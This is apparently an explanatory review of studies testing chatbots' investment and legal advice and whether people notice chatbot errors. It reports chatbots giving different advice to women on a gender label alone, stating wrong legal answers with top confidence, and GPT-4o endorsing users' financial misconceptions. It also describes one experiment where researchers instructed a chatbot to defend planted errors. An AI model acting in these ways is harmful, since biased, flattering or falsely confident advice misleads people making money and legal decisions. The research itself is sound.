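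A third of the real respondents held no stocks, and on average stocks made up about 30% of their holdings. More than a fifth of every age group had less than $10,000. Nearly all the simulated people, who followed the advice every year, owned stocks, mostly through diversified funds. Stocks made up about 65% of their savings on average, with a lower share after age 45. Virtually all of them had more than $10,000 by age 30. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

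This result is encouraging, but it compares people who follow the advice perfectly with people who behave as they normally do. Following a decent savings leaflet for 40 years would also leave anyone well ahead of the average respondent. When the researchers applied a single round of advice to the respondents' actual finances, the proportion owning stocks rose by only five to ten percentage points.

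The advice was weaker on details. After a job loss, income fell by about half and recommended spending fell by a similar percentage, even though most people had a reserve for this purpose. In retirement, over 98% of recommended withdrawals were at or below 4% of savings, a popular rule of thumb that is more frugal than the theory suggests. The chatbot also rarely told people to rebalance when market changes shifted their portfolios, as when a 50% rise in stocks increases their share of a portfolio from 60% to 69%.

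The poor results were partly due to the messages sent to the model. The researchers also tried a fuller prompt, of a kind few ordinary users would know to write, that stated all the relevant facts and told the model to act as a professional trained in life cycle planning. With this prompt, spending after a job loss became steadier and retirees spent more of their savings, but the model was no better at rebalancing.

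Chatbots did much worse in another study. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks, research finds* (2026), researchers from Rice, Michigan State and Berkeley asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to manage hypothetical household investments. All four chatbots recommended a small number of assets, favouring large technology companies that were getting heavy media coverage. In the Choukhmane simulations, people who held individual stocks had only 2–3% of their savings in them. The difference may be due to the tasks, because chatbots may be more likely to pick stocks when asked to run a portfolio than when asked where to put savings. If so, users who change their request slightly can get risky advice instead of sensible advice.

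### How personal the advice is

Choukhmane and colleagues also ran the simulation separately on messages from different groups, with the same market returns and job losses each time. Messages from women led to $60,000, or 4.1%, less wealth at age 60 than messages from men. Messages from people who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong led to $46,000 less than messages from those who got them all right. Messages from people who hadn't used AI for financial advice led to $100,000, or 5.7%, less than messages from those who had.

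To find out why men and women got different advice, the researchers took messages that didn't reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman". In a single year's advice, the recommended allocation to diversified stocks was 1.5 percentage points lower for women's messages labelled as women's than for men's messages labelled as men's. About 0.96 points of this gap came from differences in what men and women wrote, and 0.54 from the label alone. The part due to content may be reasonable, since men wrote more about stocks and women more about debt and safe savings, but the part due to the label is hard to defend because the messages were otherwise identical.

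Ross and Lo examined how many facts about a client affect the recommendation. They invented 1,000 clients whose age, income, savings, debts, time horizon and attitude to risk varied almost independently. Four OpenAI models divided each client's money among 20 investment products. Ross and Lo then fitted simple statistical models to predict the allocations from the facts about each client, and measured each fact's share of the predictive weight.

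| Model | Weight of stated risk tolerance in the stock allocation | With web search required |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% |

Ross and Lo call this heuristic collapse, meaning that a decision that should depend on many facts comes to depend on one or two. They measure it with an index that adds up the squares of the facts' weights. The index is 0.1 if ten facts matter equally and 1 if a single fact decides everything. GPT-4o scored 0.78 on stocks, nearly all of it from risk tolerance, whose weight of 0.882 contributes 0.778 when squared.

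Giving risk tolerance a large weight can be reasonable, since under Merton's rule halving a client's risk aversion doubles their allocation to stocks. The weight also depends on which clients the researchers invent, and the clients in this test ranged evenly from conservative to aggressive. The small weight on income and time horizon is more serious, because those determine whether a client can afford a loss. "Collapse" describes GPT-4o much better than GPT-5.4, which spread the weight more widely and based its cash recommendations mainly on the client's liquid assets, as a sensible adviser might.

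Web search didn't solve the problem. It made portfolios more diversified, but in the GPT-5.4 family it also made different clients' portfolios more alike. Models never used search for this task when it was optional, so Ross and Lo had to require it.

*One Advisor for the Whole World?* similarly found that leading models gave nearly uniform advice when given the same portfolio problem in 21 countries, in each country's language. Their explanations mentioned local conditions, but the advice depended more on which model a household consulted than on where it lived. The models also failed to take account of the household's assets and debts when the question stated them.

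These findings are compatible with the sensible age pattern in the Choukhmane simulations. Ross and Lo gave the models a risk tolerance for every client, whereas only about 40% of Choukhmane's respondents mentioned risk preferences when they asked about investing. A model that isn't given the client's risk tolerance has to rely on something else, and age is an obvious choice.

### When the same person answers twice

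People's stated risk tolerance is often unreliable, which makes relying heavily on it a bigger problem. American households answered the same survey question in 2007 and 2009 about how much financial risk they were willing to take, and 41% chose a different one of its four answers the second time. Some had probably changed their minds because of the financial crisis in between. But in a Swiss and German study with no crisis, about a third of people changed their answer by at least two points on a scale of 0 to 10 within six months.

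Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, used these surveys to measure how the changed answers affect AI advice. They described 800 of the American households twice, keeping age, education, income and wealth the same but using the 2007 risk answer in one version and the 2009 answer in the other. In October 2026 they asked seven models from five companies, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, what percentage of the household's financial assets should be in stocks.

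The recommendation moved by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, even though most households had given the same answer both times. Among those whose answer had changed, it moved by 24 to 35 points. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by 0.6 to 4.2 points, so chance explains little of the difference. It moved most for households under 40, by 20 points on average, compared with 10 for those aged 60 and over.

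Some movement is right, because a changed answer does carry information. Bakshi and colleagues estimated how much by treating each answer as a true attitude plus random noise:

λ = (ρ − R²) ÷ (1 − R²)

Here λ is how far an adviser should move its estimate of the client's attitude when the client's answer moves by one level. The correlation between the two years' answers, ρ, was 0.47, and the household's other facts predicted 21% of the variation in answers (R² = 0.21). λ is therefore (0.47 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21), or about a third of a level. The models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as this justifies.

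That multiple is less certain than the swings. It assumes that the advice the models gave when told the answer was very reliable reflected their own standard for how attitude should affect a portfolio. It also treats every changed answer as noise. If the answers were much more reliable, with ρ at 0.8, the multiple would fall to between 1.1 and 1.5.

One of the study's profiles can illustrate the possible financial effect of such a swing. The client is 46, has a household income of $43,000 a year and holds $37,000 in savings and investments. One answer to the risk question might lead to a recommendation of 60% in stocks and another to 30%, a typical gap for a changed answer. If stocks then fell by 35% and everything else kept its value, the client would lose $7,770 with the first allocation and $3,885 with the second.

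| | 60% in stocks | 30% in stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Amount in stocks | $22,200 | $11,100 |
| Loss in the fall | $7,770 | $3,885 |
| Left afterwards | $29,230 | $33,115 |

The difference is $3,885, more than a month of the household's income. But the lower allocation to stocks could also leave the household worse off. If there were no crash and stocks returned 7% a year and other assets 3%, then with yearly rebalancing, and before tax and charges, the first portfolio would be worth about $105,900 after 20 years and the second about $84,200.

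Warning the models that the risk answer was unreliable reduced the swings for most of them, but it also raised the average recommended share in stocks from 4% to 22% for clients who had refused to take any risk. Asking the client about the change worked much better. In a scripted test, the model had the client's previous answer and a new one that was one level away. When the client said, in reply to one question, that the new answer was a mistake, the average swing fell from 33.5 points to 1.9. When the client said the change was deliberate, the advice still changed by the full amount. Real clients will be less clear than a script, and a chatbot with no record of an earlier answer can't detect a change to ask about.

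### Why one conversation doesn't reveal the problem

A saver can check a chatbot's figure for a tax allowance by looking it up, but no website lists the correct stock allocation for a 46-year-old with $37,000. A competent adviser might recommend 60% or 30%. The chatbot's explanation doesn't help the saver judge the recommendation either, because it can mention the client's age, income and plans even when the allocation is based almost entirely on the client's answer about risk. Ross and Lo describe this as the appearance of personalised advice.

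Asking again can give a client false confidence, because the same question, repeated word for word, will probably produce nearly the same number. Free-form replies vary more than the single numbers that Bakshi and colleagues requested. When Choukhmane and colleagues ran the same message five times, the recommended stock allocation had a median standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. But few people would be alarmed by a change from 60% to 66%.

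The fault only shows up when someone changes one fact, keeps the others fixed and compares the replies. A user who suspected a problem could do a rough version of this test by giving the neighbouring answer to the risk question. But nobody could detect a half-point difference caused by the words "I am a woman" without comparing thousands of replies. The investment's later performance doesn't reveal the fault either, since a market crash makes 60% look reckless and a boom makes 30% look timid.

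### How human advisers compare

Human advisers often make the opposite mistake and respond too little to what the client says. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014) found that advisers put clients into similar portfolios regardless of the clients' risk preferences and stage of life. Chicago Booth's *Why financial advice isn't worth the fees* reports that clients' characteristics explained about 13% of the variation in portfolio risk, while advisers' own preferences explained up to 32%.

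In an experiment reported in *Do financial advisors have different beliefs than lay people?*, by Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues, professionals responded to investors' characteristics broadly as theory recommends, but their own risk aversion also influenced them. In a later study by the same team, cited by Bakshi and colleagues, a language model reacted about three times as strongly to stated risk tolerance as human advisers did. A client whose stated risk tolerance fluctuates would therefore probably get steadier advice from a human, while one with unusual but settled preferences might get more suitable advice from a chatbot.

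The University of Zurich's *LLM in risk profiling* (2025) compared bankers with ChatGPT-4 and Bard, both now old, on ten client profiles. The bankers' risk scores varied more than the chatbots', but the chatbots relied on general rules and missed features specific to individual clients.

Conflicts of interest are a more familiar problem. For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) had trained people pose as clients with different portfolios and visit financial advisers. They made over 450 visits in the Boston and New York areas, according to Schoar (2025). The advisers encouraged clients to chase past returns and pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the client already had a cheap, diversified portfolio.

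Removing advisers' incentive to sell might not be enough to improve their advice, because many believe what they recommend. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2016) found that most advisers invested their own money the same way as their clients' money, trading often and choosing expensive funds.

How AI investment advice compares with human advice depends heavily on fees. In *Financial advice behavior*, Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) asked 190 private-bank advisers in Western Europe to choose one of seven portfolios for each of ten fictional wealthy clients, and gave language models the same task. The final version covers nine models, most of which were more cautious than the advisers. According to King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), £100,000 would grow over 20 years to about £230,700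 under the average human recommendation and £189,100 under the most cautious AI one. A 1% annual fee would cut the human figure to about £190,300, almost eliminating the difference.

Many clients have paid more than 1%. Those in the Foerster study paid over 2.7% a year on average, and under the King's College assumptions, a 2.7% fee would leave about £136,500. That calculation leaves out the value of advisers' help with tax and of their talking clients out of selling in a panic. It also assumes that chatbot users keep following the advice on their own for 20 years.

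The general-purpose chatbots in these tests don't earn a commission on each fund they mention, but they do name products without being asked. Fewer than 3% of Choukhmane's respondents mentioned a specific fund or stock, while 7% of the replies recommended products from Vanguard, a large fund company. This is probably harmless, because Vanguard is known for low charges. It might not be if fund companies could pay to be mentioned, and a user couldn't tell from a single reply whether a company had paid.

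## Tests of chatbot answers on law

Legal answers are generally harder to check than tax thresholds but easier than investment choices. A tester can look up the time limit for an appeal, but whether a tenant would win a deposit dispute also depends on the facts and the evidence, and good lawyers may disagree about it. On clear questions written by lawyers, chatbots have matched or beaten lawyers doing the same research. They do worse when the question leaves out facts that matter, as laypeople's questions often do.

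### What can go wrong in a legal answer

Most of the publicity has gone to invented cases, which some people have cited in court. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, call inventing cases the simplest failure and give an example of a less obvious one. Someone who has lost a civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A chatbot could say yes and cite a federal rule that does set a 30-day limit, but another part of the same rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone given that answer on day 40 would probably give up with 20 days left.

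Laypeople can check some kinds of error much more easily than others.

| Error | How a layperson could check | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case or statute | Search for it in a free database, such as CourtListener (US) or Find Case Law (UK) | Easy |
| Law of the wrong place | See which country or state the answer covers, and ask again naming the right one | Easy |
| Repealed or amended rule | Read the current text on the official legislation website | Moderate |
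| Wrong deadline | Read the court's or tribunal's own guidance, or ask its staff | Moderate |
| Real case misdescribed | Read the judgment | Hard |
| Correct rule misapplied to the facts | Compare each condition and exception with the facts, ideally with an adviser | Very hard |

Checking that a cited source exists is easy, but it doesn't show that the source supports the answer. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that cited a real section of a New South Wales statute for a court's power to issue an arrest warrant, when the section is actually about offenders challenging the loss of their parole. Another answer gave the correct deadline for a Californian landlord to return a deposit, 21 days, but cited the wrong subsection, an error that would not have harmed the tenant.

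A misapplied rule is the hardest error to catch, since the user would have to know about an exception that the answer doesn't mention. Asking the chatbot which facts would change its answer may bring out some exceptions, but it may not list them all.

### Wrong answers given with high confidence

In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested whether a chatbot's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy on Indian contract law. If it were, people could skip many of these checks. In early 2026, they wrote 60 scenarios based on established cases, removed the names and dates, and put them to the consumer versions of three chatbots: ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), the free version of Perplexity, and Meta AI inside WhatsApp. Each reply had to give a verdict, the statute behind it and a confidence score from 1 to 10.

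Their main measure counts wrong answers with a confidence score of at least 9:

high-confidence error rate = (wrong answers scored 9 or more ÷ all answers) × 100%

Meta AI got 19 of the 60 cases (31.7%) wrong and gave all 19 wrong answers a score of at least 9.

| Chatbot | Right | Wrong | Wrong and scored 9 or more | High-confidence error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 41 | 19 | 19 | 31.7% |
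| Perplexity | 46 | 14 | 9 | 15.0% |
| ChatGPT | 53 | 7 | 4 | 6.7% |

The rate divides by all answers, so it mixes accuracy with calibration. A chatbot that makes few mistakes will get a low rate even if it gives every mistake a high confidence score. Users would benefit more from knowing how often an answer scored 9 or 10 is right. The counts give only an upper limit for this, which assumes that every right answer also scored 9 or 10. The limit is 68% for Meta AI (41 of 60 answers), 84% for Perplexity (46 of 55) and 93% for ChatGPT (53 of 57). If a score of 9 means a 90% chance of being right, Meta AI was clearly overconfident, while ChatGPT may have been fairly well calibrated. Even so, four of ChatGPT's seven mistakes had a score of at least 9, so someone who checked only the less confident answers would have missed most of them.

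Ten of the scenarios concerned a 2018 amendment to India's law on specific performance, a court order that makes someone carry out a contract. The amendment largely replaced judges' discretion over these orders with a statutory rule. It also requires a buyer to give at least 30 days' written notice before paying someone else to do the work and reclaiming the cost. Perplexity invented a seven-day period instead. In another scenario, Meta AI treated a disputed point as settled, with a confidence of 10 out of 10, although the Supreme Court had withdrawn the ruling that had resolved it.

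ChatGPT got 70% of the ten cases involving the newer statute right, compared with 92% of the other 50, and the other two chatbots' scores fell by about as much. John and colleagues suggest that the many older judgments outweigh the statute in the models' training. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Each chatbot got only one more case right in the category on damages and contract terms than it did on the statute, even though that category tested long-established principles, so the later questions may have been harder.

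The prompt probably raised the confidence scores, as John and colleagues acknowledge. It had each chatbot act as a senior jurist equivalent to a Supreme Court judge and give a definitive verdict. Few consumers would write such a prompt or ask for a confidence score. Because there were only 60 cases, Meta AI's rate has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way.

### From invented cases to incomplete answers

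Many of the figures people quote about AI's legal errors still come from two Stanford studies. In the first, from 2024, Dahl and colleagues asked models about US federal court cases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) gives that study's rates of false answers as 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2. In the second, Magesh and colleagues found false or unsupported content in 17% to 33% of answers from commercial legal research tools. The models in both studies are now obsolete, so these figures are best read as historical.

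A much newer test suggests that leaving things out is now a bigger problem than making things up. For *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 15 practising attorneys wrote and reviewed 413 questions on US law. The researchers gave the questions to 13 models released between February and June 2026, all of which could search the web and a database of court decisions. An answer passed only if it met every point on its checklist, which averaged 9.4 points, and every source it cited was valid.

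The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 42.9% of the time, and the worst passed 12.6%. This marking, like that in Saturn's test of financial answers, gives low scores to answers that are mostly right. With partial credit, the models scored between 68% and 86%. But on 29.5% of questions, the models missed at least one of the most heavily weighted points, such as the central legal conclusion. Only 4.3% of answers failed purely because of a bad source, having met every point on the checklist.

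Search greatly improved the pass rate. Without it, Claude Opus 4.8 passed only 8.7% of the time. Results also varied by subject, with an average pass rate of 44.2% on health law but 14.9% on family law, where people often have to manage without a lawyer. These were difficult research questions that each took about four hours of attorneys' time to prepare, so the pass rates are a poor guide to how often a chatbot would be wrong about a tenant's deposit.

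### Tests based on everyday problems

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on the UK government's website, which covers benefits, housing, employment and many other subjects. A language model wrote 22,066 questions in the style of internet forum posts, along with answers based on the official pages. The researchers then tested 11 models on some of these questions, splitting each reply into claims and comparing them with the official answer.

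The score combines the share of claims that the official answer supports with how much of that answer the reply covers. Suppose the official answer contains ten facts and a chatbot makes 20 claims, 15 of which it supports. The chatbot gets 0.75 for support and the maximum of 1 for coverage:

score = (2 × 0.75 × 1) ÷ (0.75 + 1) = 0.86

So a chatbot can score 0.86 while making five unsupported claims. Some of those claims may be true, since a correct fact also counts against the chatbot if the official answer omits it.

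Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest average score, 0.87. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.81, but its median was 0.96, so at least half its answers were close to perfect and a minority were very poor. The models almost never declined to answer, doing so at most 1.4% of the time when they had no example answers to guide them. A small language model marked the answers, and its errors may account for some of the very low scores, so this test is better evidence that quality varies from answer to answer than of any particular error rate.

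Curran and colleagues chose 100 problems that people had posted on Reddit, with 25 each on housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic. They rewrote each problem so that it could have happened in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. They then asked three leading models from late 2024 to answer it, cite a law and summarise that law, and two lawyers compared the summaries with the actual law. The error rate varied significantly by city, so a good result for an American user may not hold for a British or Australian one. Newer models with web search may have narrowed the gap.

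The researchers also asked each question ten times and found that answers that recurred often were less likely to be wrong. A layperson could roughly repeat this test by asking the same question in several new conversations. Disagreement among the answers is a good reason to check them. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model that learned an outdated rule may repeat it every time.

There is less evidence on consumer rights. Only some of the 40 questions in the 2025 Which? test covered the subject. In India, legal experts compared *Grahak-Nyay* (2025), a specialist chatbot for consumer complaints, with several general-purpose models, including Claude 3.5. They rated it more helpful and concise than the others, and about as accurate as the larger ones. There seems to be no test specifically on small claims.

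Most of these tests also assume that people want an answer to a question. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, by the law reform charity JUSTICE, describes conversations about live legal problems that 77 members of the British public had with chatbots and agreed to share. Many wanted the chatbot to write or improve a complaint letter. One person, contacted by a bailiff over council tax, wanted a script for the phone call. Another asked whether the chatbot agreed with their view of a possible medical negligence claim. JUSTICE has not yet assessed the quality of the replies.

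### Why passing a bar exam doesn't settle the matter

In 2023, researchers reported that GPT-4 could pass the American bar exam, which most US lawyers must pass before they can practise, though others have disputed how well it did. Lou and Shin point out that experts have already edited the questions in legal exams and benchmarks to present the relevant facts in a sensible order and leave out most of the irrelevant ones. Finding the relevant facts in a client's story is a large part of a lawyer's job, so exam results show roughly the best that a model can do for an unrepresented person.

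Suppose a British customer asks, "My £800 laptop has stopped working. Can I get my money back?" If a shop sold them a faulty laptop three weeks ago, they can usually return it for a full refund. If the shop sold it to them five weeks ago, it can usually insist on trying a repair or replacement first. If they bought it from a private individual, they may have no claim unless the seller misdescribed it. A lawyer would ask who sold it and when. A chatbot that describes consumer law accurately can still give the wrong answer if it responds as if the first case applied.

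In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much laypeople leave out when they describe a legal dispute. Sixteen undergraduates, half of them law students, read the facts of a real Chinese civil case for two minutes, then described it from memory to a legal assistant as if they were the person suing. The law students included 86.6% of the facts that mattered to the dispute and the others 68.1%, in messages of about the same length. The sample was small, and someone living through a dispute would remember it better than a student who had read about it briefly, though they might still not know which facts mattered. Lou and Shin cite a larger body of evidence from courts, including an experiment in which retired judges rated claims written by laypeople below those written by lawyers from the same facts.

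When important facts were missing, the three models tested in another part of Zhang's study flagged this only 4.2% to 7.3% of the time. In 34.4% to 41.3% of cases, they immediately predicted the verdict.

Zhang and colleagues then built a larger test from 432 Chinese judgments, with a complete and an incomplete version of each consultation. They told ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to ask for missing facts when they needed them, and a language model played the client. The models still predicted verdicts 23.84% worse on average with the incomplete version than with the complete one, so a score of 60 would fall to about 46. This was partly because they didn't always know what to ask. When the models had to ask something, Claude Opus 5 did best. Given up to two attempts per case, it asked a relevant question that the client could answer in 74% of cases.

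Lou and Shin added typing errors and irrelevant sentences to 100 exam questions. Accuracy generally fell, but they tested three small, older OpenAI models and added as many as one typing error every two words. Missing facts are probably a much more serious problem for today's chatbots than bad spelling, because a better model can work out what a misspelt word means, but the user has to supply a missing fact, such as when they bought a laptop.

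Practising lawyers found the same weakness in newer models. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) took 65 US court decisions about people who had given legal help without a licence. The cases involved immigration, bankruptcy, foreclosure, personal injury and family law. The researchers turned each client's situation into a conversation with three requests and tested it on 23 models. Four attorneys then each reviewed ten of the conversations.

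The attorneys' main complaint was that the chatbots asked too few questions. Some didn't ask people who had been in a car accident about neurological symptoms, which clients often don't mention because they are thinking about broken bones. When homeowners asked how to stop a forced sale, models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 suggested steps that would halt it, such as filing for bankruptcy. An attorney said the first step was to establish the homeowner's financial position and whether a delay would help, for instance by giving them time to sell the house for more. In another conversation, an older Llama model suggested threatening to report an insurer to its regulator, which the attorney said might count as extortion.

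This evidence shows the kinds of mistake chatbots make, but not how often they make them. The attorneys marked only 40 conversations, some with small models that few people use now, and they weren't marking blind. As lawyers, they may also be biased towards thinking that people need a lawyer. They did praise the chatbots for encouraging users to seek help and for listing places to find it. Across the full test, 81% of replies suggested a lawyer or legal aid organisation, but for a typical model the share fell by 12.6 percentage points between the first reply and the second. A user who skims the first reply may therefore miss the suggestion.

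### How lawyers compare

*VLAIR* (2025), by the AI-testing company Vals AI, is the most direct comparison with human lawyers. The company gave 200 US legal research questions to ChatGPT, three specialist legal products and a group of lawyers from an American firm. The lawyers had two weeks and could use any resource except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who had written them, weighting accuracy at 50%, source quality at 40% and presentation at 10%.

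In a July 2025 test of legal research, the AI products scored 74% to 78% overall and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80% and the lawyers 71%, according to Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025). Models have improved a great deal since the test.

Some features of the test favoured the AI products. The lawyers wrote shorter answers, which could lose points for omitting something in the reference answer. Companies could withdraw their products before publication, and at least one participating company was a customer of Vals AI. The lawyers also got fewer zeros than the AI products. Still, they scored higher on only four of the ten types of question, mainly those that needed more context or judgement. It would be hard to argue from these results that lawyers are better at looking up the law.

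The test also removed the lawyers' main advantage over a chatbot, which is that they can ask a client about missing facts. The results from Zhang and Escher suggest that chatbots are weakest at this. In the test, law firms wrote the questions, usually stated which jurisdiction's law to search, and answered no follow-up questions.

Most consumers would not realistically use a law firm instead of a chatbot. A more useful study, which none of these tests attempted, would take the same housing, benefits and consumer problems to chatbots and to a free advice line, let both ask questions, and have lawyers mark the advice without knowing which source gave it.

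## Experiments on whether people notice wrong answers, and what helps them

Researchers have also given people wrong chatbot answers to see how often they spot the mistakes, which tests of the answers alone can't show. In one experiment with 308 people, participants accepted 68% to 83% of the wrong answers, depending on how the chatbot presented them. Links to sources helped a little. General warnings that AI can make mistakes, which are the easiest remedy to require, have had weak and inconsistent effects.

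*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of 18 studies, separates doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Suppose an insurer's chatbot tells a customer that they have 90 days to report a burst pipe, when the policy says 30. The customer may vaguely doubt this but never open the policy, or may open it and misread it. Nearly all the studies measured whether people relied on wrong answers, but few measured doubt or checking directly. So when a remedy fails, it is often unclear whether people ignored it, or doubted the answer but had no good way to check. The review's intended subject was chatbots that organisations offer in their own name, but there was so little research on them that most of its evidence comes from other settings.

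### Planted errors

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted errors in the replies of a chatbot running GPT-4. They recruited 77 people from two universities, with an average age of 22. Participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They could catch errors in the ranking task from general knowledge, in the summary by rereading the article, and in the travel suggestions by searching the web. The summary contained 11 planted errors and the travel suggestions 20, such as wrong admission prices. The researchers instructed the chatbot to defend its errors if anyone questioned them.

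A browser extension logged every click, scroll, copy and paste. In the travel task, people who kept many of the errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who kept few errors tended to read the task carefully before turning to the chatbot, pasted one to three times a minute, and sometimes edited the text afterwards. In the ranking task, some people went back to the chatbot for each item, while others read its reply once and did the ranking themselves. One careful participant asked the chatbot what conditions on the moon were like and how each item might help, rather than asking for the answer.

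A small group hesitated, questioned the chatbot, and then accepted its ranking. Doubting the ranking didn't protect them, because they raised their doubts with the same chatbot that had made the mistake.

These are correlations, and participants may have pasted whole paragraphs out of boredom as much as trust. The researchers had also told participants to use the chatbot, and warned that they might cut the pay of anyone who didn't take the experiment seriously. But the pattern probably applies to some consumer uses. For instance, someone who asks a chatbot for a complaint letter and pastes it without reading it closely will also paste any mistakes in it.

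Comparisons with ordinary web search suggest that chatbots affect people's confidence more than their average accuracy. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites experiments in which people did about equally well with either tool. In one study, though, people who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when their accuracy was low. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment on choosing a car in which people liked the AI search tool better than traditional search, even when it led them to less accurate decisions. Customer satisfaction scores are therefore poor evidence that a chatbot's answers are safe to act on.

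### Legal advice from ChatGPT and from lawyers

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) examined whether laypeople would act on legal advice from AI, and whether they could tell it from a lawyer's. They wrote 18 questions on traffic, planning and property law, inspired by posts on a British legal forum, and had ChatGPT and a lawyer answer each one. Across three experiments, 288 UK residents read a mixture of the answers.

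In the first experiment, participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each answer. Those who didn't know who had written the answers gave ChatGPT's an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. A second experiment with new participants found a smaller gap in the same direction, 7.08 against 6.82. When the researchers labelled each answer with its source, the averages were 7.42 for ChatGPT and 7.30 for the lawyers, a difference that chance could easily explain. Labelling advice as AI-written therefore didn't put people off. In the third experiment, participants guessed the source of each answer more accurately than chance, so they didn't prefer ChatGPT's advice simply because they couldn't tell the two apart.

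The experiments didn't test whether readers could spot legal errors, but some of the answers show why that would be difficult. In one, ChatGPT advised someone to comply with a council that had rejected a metal fence and insisted on plain timber. The lawyer explained that a fence within the height limits doesn't need planning permission, and that the rules don't restrict its material or colour unless, for example, the property is listed or in a conservation area. Someone who followed ChatGPT's advice might have given up a fence they were entitled to build. Yet the lawyer's answer, which cited a statutory order down to the schedule and paragraph, was harder to follow.

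The average gap was at most half a point on a nine-point scale. The lawyers were unpaid, wrote short answers and could not ask questions, so a client talking to a lawyer in person might well feel more confident. Still, the results suggest that a layperson's willingness to act on an answer is a poor guide to its legal quality.

### Financial decisions

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, tested whether people can tell a good AI investment adviser from a bad one. Their results cover 60 people, who each played several investors described in short stories, such as one who wanted regular dividends from established companies. Participants told a chatbot these preferences, discussed four stocks with it, and ranked the stocks. The researchers compared each ranking with a financial expert's, using a correlation that equals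 1 when the two orders match and averages 0 when they are unrelated. Swapping the top two stocks, for instance, gives 0.8.

Half the participants compared a version that ignored the investor's preferences with a personalised version that used them. The average correlation was 0.11 for the version that ignored them and 0.31 for the personalised one. For the personalised version, it was 0.48 when more than half of the preferences had been recorded correctly and −0.23 otherwise. The negative correlation suggests that the advice was steering people towards the wrong stocks. Participants still rated the two versions similarly on six of seven measures, including trust and satisfaction.

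The other participants compared two personalities. They were more willing to use an extroverted chatbot than a reserved, conscientious one (5.5 against 4.9 out of 7), but the extroverted chatbot's users produced worse rankings (a correlation of 0.12 against 0.26). With about 30 people in each comparison, this difference in rankings could be due to chance, and the experiment might have missed small differences in ratings. The chatbots ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that is now badly out of date. Still, it is worrying that people didn't clearly prefer the personalised version even when it had understood them and its advice was much more useful.

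Talking to a chatbot can also strengthen people's existing misconceptions. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) had people who held a financial misconception discuss it with a chatbot that was not instructed to correct it. Their beliefs barely changed on average, but 27.6% became more convinced by at least five points on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 10.8% of people who did an unrelated task. Writing down reasons for the belief without a chatbot also had this effect, but about half as large.

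GPT-4o's inconsistency may explain part of the result. When the researchers repeatedly asked it about common misconceptions, its average response agreed with several of them, and its responses to a single statement could range from agreement to disagreement. Two chatbots similarly accepted the wrong ISA allowance in the 2025 Which? test. People who confidently state a false belief may therefore get support for it instead of a correction.

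Telling people that financial advice comes from AI seems to make little difference to whether they follow it. The Ontario Securities Commission, a Canadian regulator, gave people a hypothetical $20,000 to invest and a suggestion attributed to a human, an AI tool, or a human using AI. Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Are Canadians ready to trust AI with their investments?* reports that people followed the suggestion most closely when it was attributed to a human using AI. Wealth Professional's *Could AI be your next investment advisor?* adds that they had no significant preference between the AI and the human.

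There seem to be no comparable experiments on insurance. In a simple one, researchers would give people a real policy and a wrong chatbot answer about what it covers, then record how many open the policy before deciding whether to claim. Participants could settle the question by reading the policy, which isn't possible with a question about which stock to buy.

### Why people miss errors

People partly judge advice by how it reads, even when the substance is the same. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) presented the same facts, figures, recommendation and core reasoning in three styles: the neutral, analytical style of a chatbot, the structured style of a financial planner, and the chatty style of an online forum. On nine of ten measures, 285 American adults preferred the planner's style to the chatbot's by 0.20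 to 0.47 standard deviations, a small to moderate difference. Correctly labelling the source made little difference.

Presentation can explain why this result seems to contradict that of Schneiders and colleagues, whose participants preferred ChatGPT's advice to the lawyers'. The lawyers in that experiment wrote in their own way, while Kapadia and colleagues designed their planner's style to be clear and well organised. A chatbot can also adopt a planner's style on request, which would probably make it more credible without improving its advice.

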